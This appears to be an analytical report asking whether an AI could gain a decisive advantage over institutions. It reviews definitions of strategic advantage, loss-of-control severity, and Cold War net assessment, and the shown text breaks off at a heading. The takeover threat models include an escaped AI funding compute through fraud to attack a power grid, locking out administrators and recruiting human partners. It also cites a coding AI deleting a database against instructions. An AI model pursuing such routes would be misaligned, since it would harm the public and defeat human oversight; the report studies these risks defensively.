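# Assessing whether an AI system could gain a decisive advantage over institutions

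## What would it mean for an AI to gain a decisive advantage over institutions?

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems gain control that humans can no longer reverse. This worry goes back at least to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at designing machines could design an even better one, and so on until people were far behind. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* traces the idea from Good through the science fiction author Vernor Vinge to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, whose writing shaped the present debate. The simplest form of the argument is that humans and machines can be ranked on a single scale, intelligence, and that whichever ranks higher will win.

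An AI that tried to take control would face institutions as well as individual humans. Institutions are organisations that outlast their members and can act collectively, such as states, armies, central banks and large companies. When a general dies, another officer takes command, and a central bank keeps its reserves and legal powers whoever runs it. Saying anything definite about a contest with institutions requires a threat model, which specifies who attacks, with what resources, by what route and against whom. For example, copies of an escaped AI model might rent computers with money from fraud and try to shut down one country's electricity grid. That scenario is specific enough for an electrical engineer to dispute, whereas "a superintelligence defeats humanity" is not a threat model because it leaves out the resources and the route.

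### What counts as decisive

The usual term for such an advantage is Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage". *Superintelligence* (2014) defines it as "a level of technological and other advantages" great enough to let its holder achieve "complete world domination" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025, *Against racing to AGI*). An actor could have this ability and never use it. How much of an advantage is needed also depends on the period, since a technology that would have let someone dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today (EA Forum, *Decisive strategic advantage*).

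Pimpale finds this too vague for judging any particular route to power and proposes a narrower working definition. An actor has a decisive strategic advantage if it has the unilateral ability and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing technology stronger than its own, while its own development continues. Pimpale expects AI built with present methods to take months or years to go from human level to far beyond it, so several projects may advance together and none is likely to gain a lead of decades overnight. But Pimpale argues that an actor able to stop all its rivals' progress while continuing its own would eventually dominate.

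Pimpale adds the condition about will because many actors avoid risk or have moral or political limits on what they will do. For example, for some years after 1945 only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them, and senior officers argued for a preventive war on the Soviet Union, but Eisenhower was unwilling to accept the number of deaths. On Pimpale's account, an option that its holder would never take, even in retaliation, hardly counts as a decisive advantage, so the same weapon can be decisive for one actor and useless to another. A democracy would not release a disease that killed 99 percent of humanity, but a terrorist group might. How willing an AI would be to do so depends a good deal on whether it still needed people to run power stations and chip factories.

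Other writers use stricter definitions. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses one that requires the holder to be able to get its preferred outcome across all levers of power and sustain that position indefinitely. The paper says it is not at all clear that anyone could reach this position, because the attacker would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a tolerable level. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* distinguishes a decisive advantage, which means a negligible chance of failing, from an "overwhelming" one, which means succeeding with negligible losses. A state could be sure of winning a war and still expect to lose several cities, which for most governments is reason enough not to start one.

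Whether an AI has a decisive advantage also depends on how far its abilities exceed its rivals', not on whether it reaches a fixed level. Delaney agrees on this with Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who imagine AI capability as a ladder of numbered levels. A system at level 30 might dominate rivals at level 15 but not rivals at level 29. All three have competing states in mind, but the point seems to me at least as strong for an AI that has escaped control, since its opponents would have AI systems too. The escaped system would then have to be compared with institutions using the best systems that still obey them, rather than with the smartest human.

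### Capability, damage, victory and lasting control

Discussions of AI takeover often conflate four claims: that an AI is more capable than people, that it could do great damage, that it could defeat institutions that resist it, and that it could keep control afterwards. Evidence for one claim is often weak evidence for the next.

Great damage does not require superior ability. Sotala (2018) observes in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* that anyone with authority over a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war with ordinary human intelligence. Sotala coined the term "major strategic advantage" for a position strong enough to pose a catastrophic risk (ten million deaths or more), even if it offers no prospect of ruling the world. One "crucial capability" might suffice, for instance in biological warfare, cyberwarfare or the manipulation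 of people. How much of that capability an AI would need depends on how strong the world's defences are.

An AI might also attack without expecting to win. Suppose two AI systems could each succeed if they prepared for long enough. Every month of preparation improves a system's plan but also raises the chance that the other moves first, so Sotala argues that each has a reason to act early, even at poor odds. Even a terrible attack would therefore be weak evidence that the attacker held a decisive advantage.

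An AI could also win control without keeping it. It could break the resistance of existing governments and then lose its position to a later opponent, perhaps another AI, or to the failure of machinery it could not repair. Pimpale's definition in effect merges winning and keeping control, because stopping everyone else's research for good requires continual policing.

*The Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, classifies events in which people lose control of an AI by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). The last column of the table applies its three degrees of loss of control to the four claims to help distinguish them.

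| Degree | Harm and containment | Example | What it would show about the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Limited harm, easy to contain | A coding AI wipes a production database after explicit instructions to change nothing | That its users could not reliably direct it |
| Bounded loss of control | Great harm; containment is difficult and costly but possible | An AI locks administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl until staff pull the systems offline | That it can do great damage, and that it lost |
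| Strict loss of control | Maximal harm that nobody can contain | Human extinction | That the harm is permanent, though not that the AI rules anything |

Stix and colleagues separate deviation from bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of economic damage, a threshold they took from a US government assessment of national risks and adjusted for inflation. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which only 12 described an outcome specific enough to estimate its cost. Eight of the 12 were bounded loss of control, and the other four were strict loss of control, all involving human extinction. In most of the concrete scenarios in this literature, then, humanity survives and eventually contains the loss of control, so the AI's advantage falls short of a takeover.

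I would not rely on the numbers for much more than that. Lacking better data, the researchers used a single estimate of economic cost for both severity and persistence, so their plot cannot show an event that is enormous but brief, or small but impossible to stop. They also excluded human disempowerment as too uncertain, which leaves out the case that matters most here, in which people live on under an AI's control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats disempowerment as a separate endpoint from extinction and irreversible collapse, in which humanity permanently loses meaningful influence over the course of civilisation, possibly while living in comfort.

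*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, humans can lose control without an AI gaining it, for example if an AI disrupted the food supply badly enough. An AI takeover requires more, because the AI must also end up with the control that humans lost.

### Three kinds of contestant

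A rogue AI is an AI system that acts against its operators' wishes and outside their control, either alone or with human partners. A different threat comes from people who use an obedient AI to gain power for themselves. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) collects expert views that differ on whether the AI would stay obedient. Adherents of what the paper calls the dominance doctrine expect the first builder of a sufficiently advanced AI to keep control of it and overpower everyone else. Adherents of the extinction doctrine largely agree with them about how fast and how far AI will develop, but expect the builder to lose control.

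A government with an obedient AI already has an army, tax revenue and lawful authority, whereas an escaped AI would start with none of these and would probably have to hide while it acquired them. Human partners could make up part of the difference, since they can sign a lease, open a bank account and walk into a building. Sotala lists reasons why people might free or empower an AI: profit or competitive pressure, crime or terrorism, ethical conviction, confidence that the system is safe, and desperation, as when someone is close to death. People might also help an AI without thinking of it as help. For example, if a company's AI adviser had never been wrong, employees might follow its advice rather than risk their jobs by going against it.

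This report mainly considers a rogue AI, acting alone or with partners, and only briefly covers people seizing power with obedient systems. Whether an AI would turn on its operators is a separate question, and the evidence on it is poor so far. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) graded 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication, and called loss of control "weakly plausible". That phrase describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. The evidence was weak mostly because the test conditions were artificial, and the review covers systems only up to mid-2025, which today's models have long since surpassed. Analysts can assess whether an AI could gain a decisive advantage by assuming it rebels and asking what would happen next.

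### What AI agents can do in late 2026

The relevant systems are AI agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a computer or a network connection. They are strongest where a machine can check the result, as in programming and mathematics. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above the earlier Fable 5.1 on such tasks, though unlikely to be able to automate AI research fully. METR rates models by how long their tasks take human testers (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). In its original research, the length of task that the best models could complete doubled about every seven months, according to Amadori and colleagues. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues,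 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks and reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are still rising fast and have become harder to measure. Models are weaker at work that requires judgement. METR's researchers found none of the new evaluations that models designed for them useful, Newsroom America reports. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on the everyday work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. Even so, another study this November found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. This unevenness matters in a contest with institutions because an agent that breaks into a computer learns at once whether it has succeeded, while one that has to guess how a government will react may wait months to find out.

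### Why "smarter than us" is not yet an answer

Suppose that a later system has no such gaps and surpasses every human at every intellectual task. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that this alone would not establish a danger, because a system's effect on the world also depends on what it may do, what it can reach and who acts on its output. They write its effective power as

*P* = *F*(*c*, *a*, *r*, *d*, *k*; *η*)

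where *c* stands for cognitive capability, *a* for autonomy, *r* for access to resources, *d* for the authority that people have delegated to it, *k* for its coordination and coupling with other systems, and *η* for the surroundings, including the institutions and safeguards around it. They deliberately give *F* no definite form. Much of the disagreement about takeover is about that form. If the factors multiply, a brilliant system with no resources has no power at all. If they add up, enough brilliance makes good any shortage.

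The formula lists its inputs as if each could vary independently. The best argument for the importance of intelligence is that they can't, because a sufficiently capable AI might earn or steal resources and persuade people to give it authority. The dominance doctrine, as Amadori and colleagues describe it, includes a stronger version of this argument, in which AI that automates AI research widens its own lead, then uses that lead to build new weapons and a vastly larger industry. If that conversion were quick and required few resources, intelligence would account for most of a decisive advantage, since the other advantages would follow from it.

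Pimpale collects the objections that a new weapon may need large amounts of energy and slow physical experiments, that it may fail outside the laboratory, that the victim may still be able to retaliate, and that secrets leak to rivals. All of these concern the rate at which intelligence turns into other kinds of strength, which a ranking of minds doesn't measure. Net assessment, a method from defence analysis for comparing unlike competitors on many dimensions, can at least take that rate into account. If an AI needed ten years to turn its abilities into factories and weapons, institutions would have that long to notice and respond, but if it needed only a month, they might never get to use most of their advantages.

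## How does a net assessment compare two unlike competitors?

American analysts developed net assessment during the Cold War to compare the United States with the Soviet Union, which had a smaller economy, vast borders to defend and different ideas about how to fight. Its main developer, the economist Andrew Marshall, joined the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, in 1949. He later ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment for more than forty years. Schutte (2015) concludes in *Casting Net Assessment*, a biography of Marshall's early career, that he had formed most of his ideas about the method before he entered government.

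### Why a count of forces does not measure power

In *Problems of Estimating Military Power*, Marshall (1966) complained that most attempts to measure military power merely listed soldiers, divisions, bombers and budgets, leaving readers to guess how a war would turn out. He argued that a country has power only relative to a particular opponent in a particular contingency, meaning a conflict with a specified place and way of starting. If American forces grew between 1960 and 1966 but other countries' forces grew too, it is unclear in what sense the United States became more powerful.

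Geography and supply alone can make a count of forces misleading. One of the few attempts at comparison that Marshall found interesting used lines on a map of Asia to show how far away the United States and China could each support a given number of military units with existing transport. The line where the two were equal lay rather far inside the continent, even in difficult terrain such as India's northern borders. Many people had assumed that China had a much greater advantage there.

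Marshall also doubted that power is transitive, meaning that if A is more powerful than B, and B is more powerful than C, then A must be more powerful than C. Suppose A's navy could defeat the island state B, and B's air force could defeat its neighbour C. C might still defeat A if mountains kept A's ships and supplies from reaching it, in which case the three countries could not be ranked on a single scale.

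Analysts also usually assumed that both sides would handle their forces equally well. Marshall pointed out that error, bad doctrine and unimaginative planning are normal in war, and that Germany beat a French and British force of similar size in 1940. He thought the most serious gap was in understanding how governments behave. Analysts treated a government as one rational person and deduced its plans from what they assumed its leaders believed.

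Marshall and his colleague Joseph Loftus tested this habit by reconstructing how Soviet forces had developed from 1945 to the early 1960s, and found the standard explanations substantially wrong. Soviet military journals contained little new thinking under Stalin, yet the atomic and missile programmes began in those years. After his death, officers argued at length about doctrine, but the forces changed very little. When a Soviet tank marshal wrote against missiles, Western analysts took it for a personal opinion, but he was probably speaking for the tank forces in a budget fight. RAND's own planning games had a similar fault. Players designed forces that were far more coherent than real ones and scrapped old weapons much faster than any real ministry would.

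Marshall concluded that analysts could forecast an opponent's forces for about four or five years, because earlier decisions had already committed most of the budget. Forecasting further ahead required an understanding of how large organisations decide, which nobody had. Studies of business firms suggested that managers often choose among the few options their subordinates send up, and may take the first that seems good enough. They also suggested that organisations draw sweeping lessons from a single painful or pleasant episode. An assessment of institutions facing an AI would have to allow for such habits, because the best response to an attack may never reach the person who decides.

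Marshall used the term "symmetry syndrome" for military planners' tendency to match an opponent's forces, for example by responding to new bombers with more bombers rather than better air defences. At a 1958 conference on preventing surprise attack, Western delegates wanted inspectors to watch missiles and long-range bombers, while Soviet delegates wanted them to watch ground troops in Central Europe. Each side tried to persuade the other that it had misunderstood modern war. Marshall noticed that the West never proposed the obvious trade of letting each side inspect the forces it feared.

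### Six perspectives and four tools

Bracken (2006) wrote *Net Assessment* as a practical guide for military officers, and calls the method a practice, like managing a business, which people learn by doing and can get better at. "Net" means the same as in "net profit". An accountant subtracts costs from revenue, and an assessor combines the actions of "Blue" (the United States and its allies) with those of "Red" (the opponent) to see what remains.

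Bracken describes six perspectives, and the most basic is strategic interaction, in which what each side achieves depends on how the other reacts. According to Bracken, game theory, the mathematics of such situations, has not proved very useful here because big organisations split a problem among departments and may never put the pieces back together properly. In the 1950s, for example, RAND's analysts estimated the Soviet nuclear threat without knowing that the Bison and Bear bombers had engine faults. Most of the aircraft would have suffered engine failure over the Arctic before reaching the United States. A few intelligence officials knew this, but secrecy rules kept them from telling RAND. RAND's studies therefore badly overstated Soviet striking power, and their Pentagon readers had no reason to suspect that information was missing.

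Bracken cites no source for this story, so its details rest on his word. If it is right, RAND could have counted every bomber correctly and modelled every flight path carefully and still misjudged the threat, because the error came from the division of labour on the American side. Assessors therefore have to study how their own side handles information as well as what the opponent owns.

A net assessment also looks at a long time span. Governments tend to focus on the news and the next election, but military balances often shift too slowly to be noticed on either timescale. China had almost no missiles facing Taiwan in the mid-1980s and more than 800 twenty years later, although the change in any one year was small. Opinion can lag behind such shifts. In October 1941 the journalist John Gunther, who had interviewed leaders in six countries that summer, wrote that everyone knew Britain was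 the strongest military power in Asia. Within months it was plainly a distant third, behind the United States and Japan.

Assessors also look for important questions that nobody has studied. Bracken was in the room when Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist, told a Pentagon audience that his institute had the world's experts on how to end a nuclear war. When an official objected, Kahn replied that two junior employees had spent a couple of days on the question, which was more than the whole Department of Defense had done. The anecdote is a fair argument for studying neglected questions, though a couple of days' work could easily produce a bad answer.

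One perspective is bureaucratic behaviour, which Marshall had already stressed. Soviet design bureaus with political influence received more than their share of money, so an analyst who assumed that every Soviet weapon served a careful strategy against America would have misread Soviet plans. Another perspective examines asymmetries, which are differences in kind that a count of like items misses. In the 1970s, for example, General Motors watched Ford and Chrysler, which used the same technology and hired from the same labour markets. Its more dangerous competitors were Toyota and Nissan, which managed production and parts inventories differently and took market share from the American firms for thirty years.

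The last perspective is that strategy has many sides. A plan needs people, organisation and technology that work together, and competitors may care about things other than beating each other, such as access to energy. Bracken gives the slogan that America should have a military "second to none" as an example of missing these many sides, since it leaves out who gets what and whether a given ally adds to American power or drains it.

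To combine these perspectives, assessors mostly use scenarios (detailed accounts of how events might unfold), war games (in which people play the competitors and must respond to each other's moves), trend analysis, and considered judgement about the whole. These tools work on problems that are still too poorly defined for an optimisation model. Bracken advises assessors to "model simple and think complex", because large computer models often contain assumptions their builders chose to make the mathematics easier. He cites an impromptu two-hour study of British fighter losses in 1940, which influenced the decision to evacuate the army from France rather than reinforce it.

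### The criterion problem

Every one of these tools needs some standard of success. Watts (2017), in *Analytic Criteria for Judgments, Decisions, and Assessments*, examines the difficulty of choosing one, which RAND's economists called the criterion problem. They had set it out in a 1951 paper, *What Is the Best System?*. In principle, the best system *x* is the one with the greatest excess of value over cost:

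*U*(*x*) = *V*(*x*) − *C*(*x*)

Here *V* is the value of the objectives the system achieves, and *C* is the value of everything it uses up, including lives. The subtraction only makes sense if both are in the same unit, and nobody knows how to measure destroyed factories and lost aircrews in the same unit.

A ratio avoids that difficulty, since an analyst can divide targets by dollars without a common unit. But a ratio ignores scale. The RAND economist Roland McKean gave the example of an old bombing system that destroys 10 targets for $1 billion and a new one that destroys 200 targets for $50 billion. The ratio favours the old system, at ten targets per billion dollars against four, but that system might "lose a war inexpensively". RAND had made this kind of mistake itself in a huge bombing study, completed in 1950, which recommended a turboprop bomber partly because it did the most damage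 per pound of aircraft lost. The Air Force rejected the advice. Watts suggests that the study had neglected what the country would lose by failing to develop jets.

Albert Wohlstetter's study of air bases, which RAND published in 1954, shows how analysts can find a better criterion as they work. The Air Force wanted to know where to build bases overseas. Wohlstetter and his colleagues compared four arrangements, at first mainly by distance and cost. As they worked through possible wars, they came to judge each arrangement by whether enough bombers would survive a surprise atomic attack to strike back. They could hardly have chosen this criterion at the outset, because they did not yet understand the problem. Bases close to the Soviet Union did badly by this measure, so the team recommended keeping the bombers in the United States and using overseas bases only for refuelling, which also saved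 about a billion dollars in construction.

Watts argues that there is no general rule for choosing criteria, and supports this with cases that range from the war against German submarines to the economic rise of the West. He admits that he did not select the cases at random and that the claim may be impossible to prove. The cases do show convincingly that no single criterion suits every problem, but this is a weaker result, since one method of choosing could still yield different criteria in different situations. In practice the distinction matters little until somebody produces such a method. Damage, victory and lasting control are rival criteria for comparing an AI with institutions.

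### The steps of an assessment

Marshall refused to turn net assessment into a fixed routine. Watts, who worked for him, recalls that he compared an assessment to a doctoral dissertation and expected his staff to work out how to write one themselves, which frustrated many of them. But in 1976 he circulated a four-part format: a basic assessment, trends and asymmetries, uncertainties, and emerging problems or opportunities. *Evaluating Military Balances Through the Lens of Net Assessment* (Skypek, 2010) adds a blueprint based on trends, doctrine, asymmetries and scenarios. Together with the lessons about criteria, the format and blueprint provide a procedure that an outsider can follow.

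1. **Define the competition.** Name the competitors, what they are competing over and the period. An assessment can cover a region, such as Northeast Asia, or a function, such as naval or nuclear forces.
2. **State what each side wants.** Marshall's office often found American objectives harder to pin down than it expected. Revise them if the analysis shows that they conflict or cost too much.
3. **Choose the criteria and give reasons.** Check whether another reasonable criterion would reverse the result, and return to this step as the problem becomes clearer.
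4. **Describe both sides together.** Cover forces, doctrine (how each side intends to use them), training, supply, costs and habits of decision. Be as frank about one's own side as about the opponent.
5. **Trace the trends.** Go back far enough to see slow changes, and ask what would happen if they continued.
6. **List the asymmetries.** Keep those that affect the criteria from step 3.
7. **Test the picture in scenarios and war games.** A basic game has a Red team, a Blue team and a neutral Control team that decides the results of their moves. Include allies and other third parties.
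8. **Report a diagnosis.** Marshall wanted answers to four questions: whether there is a problem, how big it is, whether it is getting worse, and what causes it. State the main uncertainties, and leave the choice of policy to those who have to make it.

Skypek illustrates parts of this with two imaginary neighbouring countries, Green and Orange. Green buys new combat aircraft for ten years but cannot afford precision weapons for them. When its economy grows quickly, it buys the weapons, and a slow trend suddenly becomes an advantage in the air. Orange still has the better army and navy. Which of these asymmetries matters depends on the contingency. Orange's navy, for example, would matter little in a dispute over an inland border. An assessor would also check whether Green's doctrine had shifted from defence to attack, and how each government saw the other.

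A real case shows how much the choice of measure can matter. In 1973 the CIA put Soviet military spending at 6 or 7 percent of the country's gross national product (GNP), about the same share as in the United States. Marshall and James Schlesinger, who became defence secretary that year, saw that this could not be squared with two other common beliefs, namely that the Soviet economy was half the size of the American one and that the Soviet military spent more in absolute terms. If *G* is American GNP and the United States spent 6 percent of it, the Soviet share had to be at least

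0.06*G* ÷ 0.5*G* = 12 percent.

This took one line of arithmetic and no secret information. It also changed the diagnosis, because a Soviet Union that spent so heavily might be unable to keep up the competition. By 1986 the CIA and the Pentagon's intelligence agency had raised their estimate to 15–17 percent. Marshall's was 20–30 percent in 1987 and 35–50 percent in 2001, after a former Soviet planner told him about enormous reserves of war material. Watts thinks the higher figures were closer to the truth. Some of the gap, though, came from a disagreement about what to count, since Marshall included items such as civil defence and the cost of the Soviet Union's allies abroad.

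### The Office of Net Assessment

The US government was making "net" evaluations before Marshall's office existed. In 1953 President Eisenhower set up a small group to work out each year how a nuclear war with the Soviet Union would unfold. After its 1956 report, Eisenhower wrote in his diary that such a war would bring almost total economic collapse and leave about 65 percent of Americans needing medical care that most of them could not get. Robert McNamara, defence secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, had the group abolished in the mid-1960s because he thought it duplicated other work and gave planners too little guidance.

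President Nixon was dissatisfied with the CIA's reports on Soviet forces, so in 1971 he revived the idea with a group that Marshall led under Henry Kissinger. Kissinger's *National Security Decision Memorandum 224* set up a standing committee from the State Department, the Defense Department and the CIA to prepare national assessments. Admiral Thomas Moorer, the country's most senior military officer, had objected that the concept was ill-defined and that civilians should not assess military matters. In October 1973 Schlesinger, who had worked with Marshall at RAND, brought him and his small staff into the Pentagon.

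Marshall's influence there depended heavily on who was defence secretary. Skypek reports that it was greatest under Harold Brown in the late 1970s, when the office's findings fed into a presidential directive on nuclear targeting, and least under Brown's successor, Caspar Weinberger. The office's 1978 study of Central Europe found that the Warsaw Pact's advantage in ground forces, weighted for weapon quality, had grown from 1.5 to 1 in 1965 to 1.85 to 1 in 1977. The Pentagon responded by investing in stealth aircraft, precision weapons and satellite navigation instead of trying to match the Pact tank for tank. In the 1990s the office became known for work on how such technologies would change war, and later for work on China. Marshall retired in January 2015, and James Baker succeeded him that May.

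On 13 March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Office of Net Assessment closed. His memo moved its civilian employees to other posts and sent its military staff back to their services (Small Wars Journal, 2025). It also gave the deputy secretary 30 days to plan a rebuilt office that would fit Hegseth's priorities (Breaking Defense, 2025). The savings were small by Pentagon standards, since the office had about a dozen staff and a research budget of roughly $20 million, according to the think tank CNAS (2025), which defended it. RSIS's *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment* (2025), a commentary from Singapore, warned that the closure would push the Pentagon towards short-term concerns and make miscalculation over China more likely.

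The Washington Post reported on 24 October 2025 that Hegseth had restored the office at a lower rank, according to the reference article *Office of Net Assessment*. The same article reports that the office has a smaller budget than before. An August 2026 list of senior officials from the Department of Defense (2026) still places net assessment under "Former and Disestablished Positions". Both records can be correct if the office exists again but its head no longer holds a senior post.

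### Criticisms and replies

Clark, Patt and Walton, who support the method, acknowledge in *The Department of Defense Needs to Relearn the (Almost) Lost Art* that net assessments lack a fixed structure, are more qualitative than quantitative, and sometimes take years. The biggest difficulty, they say, is that the results depend on the analyst's creativity and intuition. Two capable analysts could study the same competitors, reach opposite conclusions, and have no agreed way to tell who was wrong.

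Watts replies that nobody can escape this, because every comparison needs a criterion that someone has to choose. RAND's bombing study was full of numbers but still depended on a poorly chosen ratio. Watts is right about that, but a critic can at least change the assumptions in a mathematical model and see what happens. An assessor who relies on judgement can offer something similar by naming the criterion, giving the reasons for it and showing which other choices would reverse the conclusion. Few readers could check whether Marshall's office did this consistently, because so much of its work was secret.

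The New York Times (2025) quotes Eliot Cohen, a political scientist who once worked for the office, as writing that many of its products were highly classified and that some went to only one or two people. Secrecy also affects the assessors, as it did RAND's analysts in the case of the Soviet bombers. Skypek adds that the armed services do not always want to give a civilian office reports that criticise their readiness, and that much of the Pentagon's data is imprecise or out of date. But he notes that much of the useful information is public. Outsiders can therefore carry out a net assessment and publish it for others to criticise, though the Pentagon rarely publishes its own.

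The weakest point of net assessment is how little its results have been verified. Much of the praise comes from people close to the office. Watts served there twice and co-wrote a sympathetic book about Marshall, and Skypek drew on interviews with current and former staff. Clark and his co-authors credit net assessment with helping to win the Cold War. They cite the US deployment of cruise missiles, which was partly meant to make the Soviet Union spend more on defences against them, at relatively little cost to the United States. Confirming this would require knowing what the Soviet Union would have spent otherwise, and Watts mentions that it had long spent disproportionate sums on air defence. He also allows that military spending may not have been the main cause of the Soviet collapse.

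American assessments were wrong in at least one important respect. Interviews with former Soviet officials after the Cold War revealed that American observers had often exaggerated Soviet aggressiveness, and that the Soviet Union had not been poised to launch a nuclear first strike. Marshall's office deserves credit for sponsoring that research, but the findings came too late to affect the competition. Bracken defends rough assessments on the grounds that large organisations usually fail by having no estimate at all, so even a rough one can help by making leaders think about a neglected problem. That is a sensible reason to commission an assessment, but almost any assessment would pass if it only had to provoke thought. Wars that have already ended allow a stricter test, because historians know the outcome and can ask which measures would have pointed to it beforehand.

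## When has superiority on one measure misled?

Analysts can go wrong with a measure of strength in three ways. They can choose the wrong measure, so that even a perfect count does little to predict who will win. They can choose a suitable measure but estimate it badly. Or they can apply a sound measure to the wrong period, for example by judging a six-week campaign by industrial strength that takes years to turn into weapons. Better intelligence about an opponent corrects only the second error, so it matters which error occurred. Five cases between 1940 and 2022 illustrate these errors, though several involve more than one.

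### Measuring the wrong thing

In May 1940, Germany attacked France and defeated it in six weeks, although anyone who counted divisions or tanks would have expected France and its allies to hold out. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Fall of France*, 151 Allied divisions faced 135 German ones. France had about 2,430 tanks and Germany 2,439, according to Doughty in *De Gaulle's Concept of a Mobile, Professional Army*. May (2000) argues in *Strange victory* that the German forces were measurably inferior, even in tanks, and that Germany's top commanders thought the attack was a long-odds gamble.

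Doughty attributes much of the result to how the two armies organised their tanks. Germany gathered its ten armoured divisions into a few large formations that could break through and keep moving. France spread three armoured divisions, three mechanised divisions and 27 separate tank battalions among eight armies, then sent them into battle piecemeal. The reasons were partly political. Many French republicans trusted an army of ordinary citizens and feared that professional soldiers might turn against the government or start a war. In 1934 Charles de Gaulle, then a lieutenant colonel, proposed a separate armoured force manned by 100,000 professional volunteers and suggested that France might sometimes strike first. The argument that followed was about professional soldiers, with little discussion of the merits of massed tanks.

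*Trying Not to Lose It* argues instead that the plan of the French commander, General Maurice Gamelin, had made the Allied position hopeless before the fighting began, and that poor doctrine only made it worse. The French gave the lowest priority to defending the Ardennes forest, which they considered impenetrable, and the main German attack came through it. According to *Strange Victory*, a review of May's book in the magazine *America*, May denies that the French and British had especially bad generals but thinks Germany had better tacticians in the field. Whichever account is right, a count of divisions or tanks would not have shown the cause. At least part of it was visible beforehand, since de Gaulle had published his criticisms in a book six years earlier.

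In the Battle of the Atlantic, German submarines (U-boats) tried to cut Britain off from North America. The usual measure of progress was the tonnage of merchant ships sunk, and by that measure Germany did very well in 1942. Watts reports that in November alone U-boats sank nearly 730,000 gross tons (a measure of a ship's internal volume), while Germany lost only 13 submarines. The Allies feared they would not have enough ships to invade Europe in 1943 or even 1944.

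But American, British and Canadian shipyards built about 7.1 million gross tons of shipping in 1942, a million more than the U-boats sank. The Allied ocean-going fleet grew from about 41 million gross tons in December 1941 to about 57 million three years later. Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded Germany's submarines, had calculated before the war that he needed 300, but in March 1941 he had only 27 ocean-going boats ready for combat. Watts agrees with the historians who think Germany never came close to cutting Britain's supply line.

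The table combines Watts's figures for the decisive months. His figures for total losses and construction end in April.

| Month in 1943 | Allied shipping lost, all theatres (gross tons) | Shipping built in US yards (gross tons) | Merchant ships sunk in North Atlantic convoys | U-boats sunk on the same routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 203,128 | 647,000 | 18 | 3 |
| February | 359,328 | 792,000 | 20 | 14 |
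| March | 627,337 | 1,005,000 | 58 | 11 |
| April | 327,943 | 1,076,000 | 16 | 12 |
| May | – | – | 19 | 35 |

Shipbuilding explains why losses on this scale could not starve Britain, but not why Dönitz withdrew from the North Atlantic in late May. In March his U-boats sank more than five merchant ships for every submarine lost, but in May he lost almost two submarines for every ship sunk. Watts compares such figures to a football score, which shows who is ahead but not why. An analyst who assumed in March that the ratio would last another two months would have been badly wrong.

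Part of the explanation is that the Allies grouped merchant ships into escorted convoys and steered them away from the U-boats. Between January and May 1943, 96 percent of the merchant ships on these routes got through. Steering around the U-boats depended on knowing where they were, and Dönitz's close control of them by radio made this easier. British codebreakers at Bletchley Park could read the messages from mid-1941, lost access in February 1942 when the German navy improved its Enigma cipher machines, and regained it that December. German codebreakers also read Allied convoy messages, from September 1942 until the British changed their cipher the following June. In March 1943, when Bletchley Park temporarily lost access again, U-boats sank 22 of the 90 merchant ships in two convoys and lost only two of their own.

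Knowing a submarine's position was of limited use without ships or aircraft to attack it. The average convoy had 6.1 escorts in 1942 and 8.3 in 1943. Long-range bombers began to close a gap in the middle of the ocean where U-boats had been fairly safe from aircraft. The bombers also carried a new radar that German receivers could not detect. Ralph Bennett, who had worked at Bletchley Park, thought codebreaking was decisive, while the historian Phillips O'Brien considers it secondary. Watts doubts that anyone can prove either view, because so many causes interacted over several years.

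The American atomic monopoly is a more extreme case. Only the United States had atomic bombs between 1945 and 1949, so its advantage, measured as a ratio of atomic forces, would have been infinite. Yet the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and that June Soviet forces began a blockade of West Berlin that lasted almost a year. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

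The American monopoly on atomic weapons was less useful than it might seem. The United States had about ten bombs in 1946 and roughly two hundred in 1949. Until 1948, only a few dozen specially modified B-29 bombers could carry them, and these needed overseas bases to reach most Soviet targets. In May 1949, a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon studied a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. They estimated that the attack could kill 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, but would not by itself force a surrender or seriously hinder a Soviet advance into Western Europe.

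Advocates of preventive war wanted the United States to use its advantage before it disappeared. Pimpale observes that both sides knew the opportunity would be short, because spies were passing American data to the Soviet bomb programme, but that the idea never got beyond a strategy exercise. Eisenhower rejected preventive war after he became president in 1953, when the American arsenal was far larger and, on Pimpale's account, the Soviet Union still lacked a practical way to strike back. The United States therefore lacked the means to turn its monopoly into dominance in the 1940s, and was later unwilling to use its advantage.

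This case does not prove that an atomic attack would have failed, because nobody tried one. The historical record also can't establish how much the bomb achieved as a threat, because Stalin might have gone further in Europe without it.

### Estimating the right thing badly

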